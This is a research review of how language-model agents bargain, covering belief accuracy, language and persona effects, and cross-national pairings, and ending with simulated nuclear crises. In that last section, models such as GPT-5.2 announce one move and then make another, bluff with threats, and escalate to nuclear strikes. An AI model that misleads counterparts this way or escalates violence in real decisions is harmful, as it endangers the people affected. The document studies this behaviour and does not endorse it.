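The overall belief error is the average of the errors on limit, urgency and stance, and 0 is a perfect score. Suppose the rules allow prices from 0 to 200, and the seller has a limit of 60, an urgency of 0.8 and a conciliatory stance. The buyer's agent guesses a limit of 80, an urgency of 0.5, and a stance that is 50% likely to be conciliatory, 30% neutral and 20% aggressive. The three errors are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.19, which average about 0.20. The 13 models scored between 0.21 and 0.27.

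A model can get a low error score even when its guess is seriously wrong. In this example, the agent's guess is off by only a tenth of the allowed price range, but if its own limit is 100, that is half the bargaining range. The score also treats guesses of 40 and 80 as equally bad, so it can't show whether a model tends to guess too high or too low. Because it combines errors about limit, stance and urgency, it doesn't show how well a model estimates the limit alone. Stance contributed more to the models' errors than limit or urgency did.

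### High deal rates, unequal prices

Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 93% of the possible deals. The other, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed 52%. The models were also good at recognising when no deal was possible. Each faced 600 such cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made the only agreement.

The twelve models differed much more in the terms they got. Their average share of the surplus, counting a missed deal as zero, ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. In the electricity sale, where the surplus is 40, that gap is roughly the difference between a buyer paying 79 and paying 72.

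| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.66 | 0.229 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.62 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 0.251 |
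| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | none |

The fixed rule is a program that moves 30% of the way toward its own limit with each offer. It made no estimates about the counterpart, but it closed as many deals as the best language model and got twice GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus.

Models with more accurate stated beliefs didn't consistently get better terms. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but a middling share of the surplus. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest belief error but got a larger share than Grok and more than three times GPT-4o-mini's share.

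To measure these differences in money, Zhang and colleagues added costs and resale values to 192 purchasing scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. These figures include every kind of bargaining failure, so only part of the loss can come from misjudging the seller.

### More rounds and more words didn't help

For every leading model, the error in its estimate of the other side's limit stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, even though each new price gave it more evidence about that limit. This could partly be a selection effect, because easy negotiations end early and the later rounds may contain a larger share of counterparts that are hard to read. Even so, a model that learned steadily from the prices would probably show some improvement.

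Informative messages didn't help the models either. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts that follow similar pricing rules but differ in what their messages reveal. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when the messages reflected the counterpart's true stance than when they were noncommittal. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine models. A loss of 0.063 would cost the electricity buyer about $2.5 million.

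Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages lead models to concede too much and pressure makes their bargaining erratic. The hostile counterpart was the hardest for most models. An agent could therefore read a counterpart's manner correctly and do worse because of it. If negotiators from one country usually write more warmly than those from another, their agents might get better terms even if their limits are the same and they have no more resolve.

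Friendly or threatening messages did less harm to all 11 models in a second version of the test, where the models bargained over products from Amazon and could see each product's past price range. Published power prices might similarly limit the effect of tone on the electricity contract, but a border substation has no market price.

### What correct probabilities were worth

Zhang and colleagues calculated how an ideal player would bargain with the program, to find out how much language models would gain from better beliefs. This player knows the program's rules but not its hidden limit, urgency or stance. It works out the correct probabilities for these from the prices and cues, then chooses the offer with the highest expected gain. The best language models achieved about three-quarters of the ideal player's result.

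The researchers then gave the models help in two steps. First, they supplied the correct probabilities in every round, including the average estimate of the limit and a range that contained the limit with 90% probability. They call any improvement from this the inference part of the gap between the model and the ideal player. Next, they told the model the exact limit, urgency and stance, and they call the further improvement the uncertainty part. They call the remaining gap the control part, because the model had the facts but chose poor offers.

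| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 gains 20 on average and the ideal player gains 30. Given the correct probabilities, the model would gain 20.1. Given the exact facts, it would gain 33.1, more than the ideal player, who has only the probabilities. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct probabilities and hardly better when given the exact facts.

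Opus 4.7's stated beliefs didn't improve as the evidence accumulated, so it seems unlikely that the 1% is entirely due to the model having already worked out the correct probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a small inference part doesn't prove that a model's beliefs were good. Knowing the hidden facts more accurately may have little value against some counterparts, such as those that react mostly to the model's own recent offers.

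Calling the largest part "uncertainty" can also mislead, because the ideal player faces the same uncertainty and still does much better than a model with the correct probabilities. The ideal player can use those probabilities to calculate the best offer. It also knows the program's rules, so it can predict how likely the program is to accept 70. A model with only the correct probabilities could mispredict that response.

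Better estimates of limits therefore seem unlikely to fix bargaining by themselves. The results for Opus 4.7 and Grok suggest two other remedies. One is to give the agents each other's true limits, for example through a protocol for disclosing or verifying them. The other is to have a separate program that can calculate with probabilities choose the offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) offers some support for the second. In bargaining games with several players, it compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which update probabilities as evidence arrives. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The people and the language models had similar gains.

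Neither remedy would necessarily benefit both sides. Opus 4.7 already closed 98% of the possible deals, so almost any further gain would have to come from better prices, at the counterpart's expense. A government would have little reason to reveal its limit to such an agent without learning the other side's limit in return.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In further tests that exposed more of the simulator's hidden information, the leading models closed only a limited part of the gap, so Opus 4.7's result may not be typical. The program also has no beliefs about the model it faces, so TERMS-Bench can't test second-order beliefs.

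### Knowing the other side's priorities and giving way to them

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what models know and how they act. Two copies of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten contract terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

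In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list ranking the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The seller could use this list to trade a term the buyer cared about for a higher price. In the results below, a score of 0 is as bad for an agent as no deal, and 1 is its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
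|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but it showed no sign of the gain one would expect from knowing what the buyer wanted.

The agents had taken in the information in their instructions. Another language model read their written reasoning and recorded what they believed about each other's priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, buyers who had been told the other side's priorities identified them correctly about 70% of the time or more. Agents who hadn't been told also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the offers.

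Cosentino and colleagues then checked what agents gained when they conceded something they believed the other side wanted. A good negotiator would usually get something valuable in exchange, but these agents' gains on their own top priorities were typically close to zero or negative. When only one agent had the list, that agent tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior ended up with nearly the same price as sellers that got their way, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

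In another test, both agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This didn't bring the contracts closer to the best available trades, and among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Each agent's proposals were often sensible, but its next proposal didn't build on the other side's reply.

When each agent had a list, their combined result rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their contracts were closer to the point where neither could do better without the other doing worse. Looking only at the informed side would miss this benefit. Two governments that wanted a good joint agreement might find the lists useful, even if neither gained an advantage over the other.

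This experiment also provides little evidence about limits. Each agent's worst permitted contract was exactly as good as no deal, so nearly any contract was acceptable and the agents had little reason to ask how far the other side could go. The equivalent in the electricity sale would be an agent that knows how much the seller values the substation but doesn't use this to get a better price for the power.

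An agent may also fail because it doesn't know its own principal well enough. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange that followed Project Deal, employees each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded on their behalf. An agent would have correctly picked which of two books its owner preferred 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. If a ministry's agent signs a bad contract, the ministry might think the agent misjudged the counterpart when the cause was the ministry's own incomplete instructions.

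### Finding a limit by making offers

An agent that can't estimate a limit accurately can sometimes discover it through a series of offers. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, studied this in a tournament among five leading models. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for an offer. (A Yale analysis reported in December by Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) appears to be the same tournament, since the university, the number of models and the number of negotiations all match.)

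The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling, then conceded gradually. It had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. In the earlier example of a single final offer, a seller that asked for more made fewer sales. A seller that can lower its price later avoids much of this trade-off. Suppose it asks for 120, then 105, 95, 85 and 72. A buyer with a limit of 100 may accept 95 to avoid further delay, while a buyer with a limit of 75 waits for 72. The seller doesn't have to guess either limit to get more from the buyer who can pay more.

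This method works badly when the agent concedes quickly, because it skips prices the other side would have accepted. A cautious model that made large concessions had the lowest share of the surplus as a buyer and the lowest deal rate. Weaker models did well only when the bargaining range was wide enough to absorb their mistakes.

A high opening may work partly because language models give too much weight to the first number they see. In the car negotiations, the final price was strongly related to the first price either agent proposed, but only weakly to how much the buyer and seller cared about price. A better model or a person might be harder to influence this way.

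People may also adjust more to their counterpart than models do. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four language models in a house sale where the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People adapted to the situation and inferred the other side's position, while the models tended to anchor at one end of the bargaining range regardless of their bargaining power. The paper concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but the four it tested were small models such as GPT-4o-mini. The newer models in TERMS-Bench got at least about three times GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus.

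Offers can reveal other private facts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Both know all the costs and prices, and how much each side loses by waiting.

A rational seller would open with a contract designed for a buyer expecting to sell 80 units. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that the buyer expects to sell 40, and in the theoretical benchmark they agree in the next round. The language models that opened as sellers instead proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway, which is too many for a buyer expecting to sell 40 and too few for one expecting to sell 80. This resembles treating the average of the possible sales figures as the buyer's actual figure,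 which could also explain why correct probabilities helped so little in TERMS-Bench.

When each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational benchmark. The agreements realised 95.4% of the possible gains, but only 66.2% after subtracting the penalty Liang and Xu set for delay. A round between AI agents takes seconds, so that penalty would be much smaller in practice unless a minister had to approve each offer.

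Extra rounds aren't always a sign of misjudgment. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but achieved more of the possible gains (98.9% compared with 91.0%). The weakest models also agreed to a contract that lost money for at least one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

### When American and Chinese models negotiate

The counterparts in these experiments differ in private facts, such as limits and expected sales, and sometimes in manner, but none were given different national values. In TERMS-Bench, a seller whose limit is 81 because of its costs would behave exactly like one whose limit is 81 because it dislikes depending on the buyer. A real government's reaction to an offer might depend on why it has that limit, as it did for the seller of the battlefield substation. These experiments also involve sales, and forecasting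 how far an opponent would escalate a military crisis may be a different skill.

The models come from different countries, which allows limited comparisons. In TERMS-Bench, the five Chinese models had an average belief error of 0.233 and the eight American ones 0.239, so the developer's country made almost no difference to how accurately a model judged a counterpart with no nationality.

Liang and Xu also paired leading models from different developers. The American models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro negotiated with the Chinese model Qwen3-Max 960 times. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but some contracts realised a larger share of the possible gains than others.

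| Seller | Buyer | Gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 98.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | above 98% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 91.9% |

Liang and Xu's explanation for the lower figures, that Qwen is a weak seller, can't be complete. Qwen realised 98.7% of the gains when it sold to a copy of itself, and the loss appeared only when it sold to an American model. Brett and Okumura found a similar pattern in people, with mixed pairs doing worse than either kind of matched pair.

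Misjudging the buyer's demand is one possible cause. An American model that expected to sell 80 units might have acted as if it expected to sell 40, and Qwen might have believed it and agreed to too small an order. But Qwen might also have agreed to the wrong quantity without any mistaken belief about the buyer. Liang and Xu didn't measure what the sellers believed about demand, so we can't tell from the contracts which happened. The comparison included only one Chinese developer, so the pattern could also be specific to Qwen.

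## What changes when agents negotiate in another language or persona

Negotiating agents can differ in their working language and the persona in their instructions as well as in their developer's country, and a government can change the first two more easily. Asking models political questions in Mandarin moved their answers toward China, and several experiments published in 2026 tested whether language also changes the deals that agents make.

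### Twelve sales in English and Korean

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash play both buyer and seller in 12 sales from Craigslist listings, including cars, phones and housing. Both sides knew the listing price, and each had a private target price. The agents negotiated every sale in English and in Korean. The Korean versions kept the American locations and dollar prices.

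The researchers also told some sellers that they needed cash quickly. They told cooperative buyers to concede readily, and headstrong buyers to hold to their target and concede "only when it seems necessary to avoid losing the deal entirely". Neutral buyers received no instruction about style. Three runs of each combination made 432 negotiations, two of which produced unreadable output.

The seller opened at the listing price, and the two sides then took turns for up to 16 messages. Each message listed an action and a price separately from its text, so the researchers could track concessions without interpreting the wording.

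The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

| Buyer | Seller needs cash | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No | 100% | 97% |
| Cooperative | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Neutral | No | 11% | 50% |
| Neutral | Yes | 39% | 97% |
| Headstrong | No | 14% | 28% |
| Headstrong | Yes | 54% | 92% |

Across both kinds of seller, headstrong buyers reached a deal 34% of the time in English and 60% in Korean. Compared with giving the buyer no style, the headstrong instruction raised the deal rate by 9 points in English and lowered it by 14 in Korean.

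This reversal may have happened because the neutral English buyer was already very rigid. When the seller was in no hurry, 32 of the buyer's 36 negotiations failed. In 28 of those, the buyer treated its target as a hard limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. The headstrong instruction, by contrast, mentioned conceding to save a deal.

### Sellers came down further in Korean

Buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages, and the difference appeared later. Eom and Khandwekar measured concessions as a share of the distance between the two sides' targets. Suppose the buyer in the electricity sale aims for a price of 60 and the seller for 100, a distance of 40. On that scale, sellers negotiating in Korean lowered their price by about 14 more than those negotiating in English, while buyers negotiating in Korean raised their offers by about 3 less. The final gap was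 about 11 smaller in Korean.

Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, but Eom and Khandwekar warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because language changed which sales ended in a deal. The comparison is cleaner for cooperative buyers, who closed nearly every sale in both languages. Their deal rates showed no language effect, but their prices were still lower in Korean, by about 9 on the electricity scale when the seller was in no hurry and by about 13 when it needed cash.

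The experiment can't show which failed sales were mistakes. The seller's target was above the buyer's, so every deal required at least one side to give up its target. The instructions named no worst acceptable price, so each agent had to decide for itself where to stop. An English buyer that walked away at its target may have lost a good deal or done what its owner wanted.

Politeness might explain part of the difference. According to labels assigned by another model, Korean sellers softened 11.7% of their refusals, counteroffers and similar moves, compared with 3.6% for English sellers. Eom and Khandwekar checked these labels only informally and say that the labels don't establish a cause.

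Eom and Khandwekar repeated the whole experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, a Chinese model. The deal rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, and sellers again conceded more in Korean. The estimated increase of 13.9 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 28.7, so the researchers call this directional support and not a replication. The reversal disappeared, with headstrong Qwen buyers reaching more deals than neutral ones in both languages.

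The instructions changed language along with the conversation, and the Korean word for "firmly" may be weaker or stronger than the English one. The experiment also covered only 12 American listings, and its results don't show how Korean people bargain.

### Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept most of the instructions in English but told the agents to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. For the English games, they left out that instruction. Four models played three kinds of game against each other, for a total of 4,320 games. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

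In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed amount, and if the other refuses, both get nothing.

| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

The falls in acceptance were statistically significant for Gujarati and Punjabi but not for Hindi. Punjabi proposers offered less, which could explain some of the extra refusals. Gujarati proposers offered the same as English ones on average, but 16% of their offers were refused, compared with 7% in English. A proposer that had learned from English games how often an offer of 43 succeeds would therefore have overestimated its chances in Gujarati. However, Gujarati offers also varied more, so some of the refusals may have been reactions to unusually low offers.

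The pattern held across two rewordings of the language instruction and a version written in each language's own script. This suggests that the language of the conversation can affect agents even if the instructions stay in English, a possibility the Korean experiment couldn't test.

Language had little effect on price bargaining between a seller with a minimum price and a buyer whose maximum was 20 higher. In every language, at least 97% of negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was 7.1 above the seller's minimum in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 above it in the other languages, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o sold for 19 to 20 above its minimum, while GPT-3.5 sold for less than 1 above.

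In the third game, agents with different resources could trade them. They exchanged about 17% more units in the Indian languages than in English, but ended up with the same payoffs.

Language changed prices in the Korean experiment but hardly at all here, possibly because Sinha and colleagues gave each agent a limit, while Eom and Khandwekar gave only a target. Language may matter more when an agent has to work out its own stopping point. The two experiments also used different models and languages, so this explanation needs a direct test.

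### Writing in German while reasoning in English

Some models plan in one language and write in another. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) had models play three cooperative and bargaining games against copies of themselves in English, German and Italian, and examined the private reasoning that some models produce before each message. When the game was in German or Italian, Claude 4 reasoned in that language about 84% of the time. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly reasoned in English, and used the game's language in only 6% of cases for German and 3% for Italian.

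In the game closest to a negotiation, two agents divided a set of items that they valued differently. Hakimov and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they followed the rules and how good the division was. Claude 4 scored 94 in English and 80 in German, while GPT-5-mini rose from 76 in English to 83 in German. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS fell from 50 in English to 29 in Italian, even though it reasoned in English both times.

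We can't tell from these scores whether an agent became firmer or softer, because a badly formatted proposal lowers the score just as a poor division does. But they do point to another source of misprediction, since a German counterpart might take a strange offer from GPT-OSS as a sign of unusual priorities when the model had only made a mistake in German.

Reasoning before answering affected models' scores more than language did. Across all games and languages, GPT-5 averaged 92.5 with reasoning on and 61.1 with it off. Claude 4 and Qwen-3 also scored more than 20 points higher with reasoning on.

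### How wrong would a forecast from the other language be?

None of these researchers asked an agent to forecast the other side's behaviour, so the calculation below is an inference from Eom and Khandwekar's results. It assumes that an agent has learned exactly how often each kind of buyer reaches a deal in English, then applies those rates to Korean. The last column shows the error when the agent stays in English but applies Gemini's rates to Qwen.

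| Buyer's instruction | English to Korean, Gemini | English to Korean, Qwen | Gemini to Qwen, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0 points | 15 points | 50 points |
| Neutral | 49 points | 14 points | 3 points |
| Headstrong | 26 points | 13 points | 1 point |

An agent that had learned what "headstrong" means from Gemini buyers negotiating in English would expect 34% of negotiations with headstrong buyers in Korean to succeed, but 60% did. If the seller needed cash, the agent would expect 46% to fail, but only 8% did. It would also overestimate the risk of either side breaking off the talks, which happened in 41% of these negotiations in English and 22% in Korean. A seller's agent that overestimated this risk might make unnecessary concessions.

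An agent that learned in Korean would make the opposite error in English. It would expect headstrong buyers to keep negotiating, so it would push them too hard and lose sales.

More experience in the same language wouldn't correct either error. But the last column shows that language isn't always the main problem. A forecaster that knows a buyer is cooperative can infer little about the deal rate unless it also knows which model it faces.

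The same inference can show how much the error costs. Suppose a buyer's agent has seen how far English sellers come down and uses this to judge sellers' limits. With targets 40 apart, it would estimate a Korean seller's limit about 14 too high. Under the earlier rule for a single final offer, its offer would rise by half that, or about 7, which is $7 million in the electricity sale. An agent that had learned from Korean sellers would offer an English seller 7 too little and might lose the deal.

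Both calculations attribute a pair's behaviour to one side. Headstrong Korean buyers may have stayed in the talks only because Korean sellers kept lowering the price. If so, a Korean buyer facing an English-speaking seller who held firm might leave as often as an English-speaking buyer would.

### Agents from different countries at the same table

In the sales that Liang and Xu ran between American and Chinese models, the models differed in both how they divided the gains and how much they gained in total. Matched pairs are therefore an unsafe basis for predicting how a mixed pair will negotiate.

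| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 54% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 79% |

As a buyer, Qwen got 91% against itself but only 59% against GPT-5.2, because much of the 91% came from facing a soft seller. GPT-5.2 looked like a weak buyer against itself but got 66% from Qwen. A government that tested its agent only against copies of the same model would have overestimated Qwen as a buyer or underestimated GPT-5.2.

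Liang and Xu repeated the matched pairs with numerical offers and no messages, and the differences between developers remained, so the agents' wording doesn't explain all of this. Without messages, five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the surplus, but GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%. Restricting agents to numbers would remove differences in tone and politeness, but it wouldn't make the agents bargain alike.

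Liang and Xu also gave each agent a number for its patience, which set how much value a deal lost each round, and told both sides both numbers. Across the mixed pairs, buyers got 81% of the surplus when they were the more patient side and 46% when the seller was. This difference was larger than any caused by changing which model played the seller. A number might keep its meaning across languages better than a word like "headstrong", although nobody seems to have tested that.

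Knowing the number doesn't make behaviour easy to predict. In the theoretical benchmark, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets only 13%, so a seller that expected the buyer to respond rationally would have greatly overestimated how much the buyer would give up.

Liang and Xu used models from different countries but didn't give them national values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Peking University did so in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). They trained eight agents on World Values Survey answers from the United States, China, Russia, Iraq, Mexico, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. They then formed seven mixed pairs, including the United States with China and Denmark with Iraq, and had them seek common positions on 457 disputed social and political questions.

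Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, each agent revised its answer once after considering the other culture, and mostly kept its original position. In the second, the agents debated until each endorsed the other's view. The American and Thai agents' shared positions moved toward the American starting point, which the researchers attribute to a Western bias in the underlying models. In the third, the agents took turns proposing principles and earned credit for staying close to their original views, for resembling the other side's views and for saying something new. Their final positions were roughly halfway between the two starting points.

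The debate result suggests that an agent can argue for its assigned national values at first and then drift away from them. A counterpart that judged the Thai agent by its opening statement would overestimate its resolve. But the agent lost nothing by drifting, because the debate had no prices, limits or losses from failing to agree. The scoring also rewarded text that resembled the other side's, so an agent could raise its score without giving up anything its government cared about.

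### The comparison nobody has run

*ASTRA (2025)*, which tested a negotiating agent only in English, called for research on how agents trained in different languages interact. The later language experiments didn't test this, because both sides always used the same language. Human negotiators ran into trouble when one side stated its priorities and the other implied them. Two agents using the same language may be less likely to differ in that way.

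Agents in the language experiments were not asked to estimate the other side's limit either. Agents in TERMS-Bench were, but they negotiated against a program with no national values. No published experiment appears to have recorded what agents with different national values believed about each other as they bargained over terms with known limits, so it is unknown whether such agents misjudge each other's limits more than agents with similar values do.

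Eom and Khandwekar recommend pairing Korean buyers with English sellers and vice versa, and varying the language of the instructions separately from the language of the conversation. Adding a fixed limit for each side would show which failed sales were mistakes. Asking both agents for estimates before the first offer and after every reply would show whether they misjudged each other.

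## Misjudged resolve in simulated crises between states

Misjudging resolve is most dangerous in a military crisis, where it can lead to a war that neither side wanted. In an early test of language models in simulated crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act for eight nations over a simulated 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the results: all five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and followed no predictable pattern. But escalation alone doesn't show that the models misjudged each other's resolve, because a model can escalate while reading its opponent correctly.

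In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded what each side expected as well as what it did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, with each player leading a nuclear-armed state. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

### How the games recorded each forecast

One model led State Alpha, which had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. Each turn, each model first reflected on the crisis, including how far it could trust the opponent's announcements and how predictable its own moves were to the opponent. It then predicted which of 30 options the opponent would choose next. Finally, it announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it announced.

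Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. Each side therefore had to base its forecasts on the record so far, mainly a list of what the opponent had announced and done in the last five turns. The side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of 5 points won the game outright.

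Each model committed to a forecast before it could see its opponent's move, so Payne could compare the forecast with the move. In one game, GPT-5.2 forecast that Claude would make border incursions, but Claude moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. This comparison measures errors about the next move directly and errors about resolve less directly. Still, a model that repeatedly forecasts milder moves than its opponent makes is probably underestimating how much risk that opponent will accept.

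### What an error of 85 points means

Payne gave every option a number, which the models never saw. These are some of them:

| Points | Option |
|---|---|
| 10 | Recall the ambassador |
| 50 | Border incursions |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 | Nuclear test as a demonstration |
| 350 | Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces |
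| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

GPT-5.2 forecast border incursions, worth 50 points, but Claude's actual move was worth 175, so the error was 125 points. The models' results across many turns follow. A positive bias means opponents did more than the model expected.

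| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text reports the average errors for the nine open-ended games, which had no deadline, but an appendix reports the same figures for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because it counts about 650 forecasts, or roughly two for each of the tournament's 329 turns.

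The actions are not evenly spaced on the scale, so the same error in points can be serious or trivial. Recalling an ambassador is 80 points away from bombing targets deep inside the other country, while two kinds of nuclear threat near the top of the scale are 100 points apart. A forecast of border incursions counts as "within 50 points" when the opponent starts an all-out conventional war. The averages also hide rare large errors, since nine errors of 20 points and one of 670 average 85.

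GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents and Gemini to overestimate them, while Claude's errors largely cancelled out. GPT-5.2's bias seems to come from guessing too low more often, since its low guesses missed by 135 points on average, less than Claude's (172) or Gemini's (179).

Random accidents make these figures harder to interpret. When a model chose a nuclear threat or another nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move up to three steps more aggressive. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. They occurred on 46 turns and caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks.

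No forecaster could have foreseen the accidents, which affected about 7% of moves and typically added 100 to 300 points. If Payne measured errors against the moves as altered by accidents, the accidents would have added roughly 10 points or more to the average underestimate. That could explain part of GPT-5.2's bias of 43, but probably not most of it.

### A record of restraint before a deadline

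The largest errors came in games with deadlines. In one, GPT-5.2 led Alpha and Gemini led Beta. The scenario told both that losing would mean the end of their government, and whoever held more territory after turn 20 would win. These were GPT-5.2's last moves:

| Turn | Announced | Chose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Conventional assault (80) |
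| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725) |

GPT-5.2 had threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini concluded that it was bluffing about nuclear weapons. For turn 19, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 instead chose strikes worth 725 points, 625 more than forecast. An accident then turned those strikes into an all-out nuclear attack, raising the error to 900 points.

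Gemini's reading of the record was reasonable, but the record came from turns in which GPT-5.2 lost little by holding back. A leader who is behind on turn 5 can hold back and recover later, but by turn 19 holding back meant almost certain defeat. GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it was losing on the only measure that counted. Gemini could also see the territory and the deadline, but it treated its opponent's resolve as a fixed trait, when that resolve depended on what the opponent would lose by giving way. A deadline can also weaken resolve. The electricity buyer with winter three weeks away conceded sooner because it needed a deal, whereas in this crisis conceding meant losing everything.

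Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation to strike when Gemini least expected it, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 announced the strike accurately, stating 725 and choosing 725, but Gemini couldn't see the announcement in time. The misleading signal was GPT-5.2's nuclear threat on turn 18, which it didn't carry out.

Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game. On turn 11 it led by 3.98 points and wrote that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat "suggests their resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear test (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won.

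In both games, Payne says, the models identified the danger but failed to include it in their forecasts. The format may partly explain this, since a model had to name a single move instead of giving probabilities. If an opponent has an 80% chance of choosing 80 and a 20% chance of choosing 850, then 80 is a sensible forecast because it is the most likely move, but over many such turns that forecast will be 154 points too low on average. Asking the model for the probability of a nuclear move would show whether it had really missed the danger.

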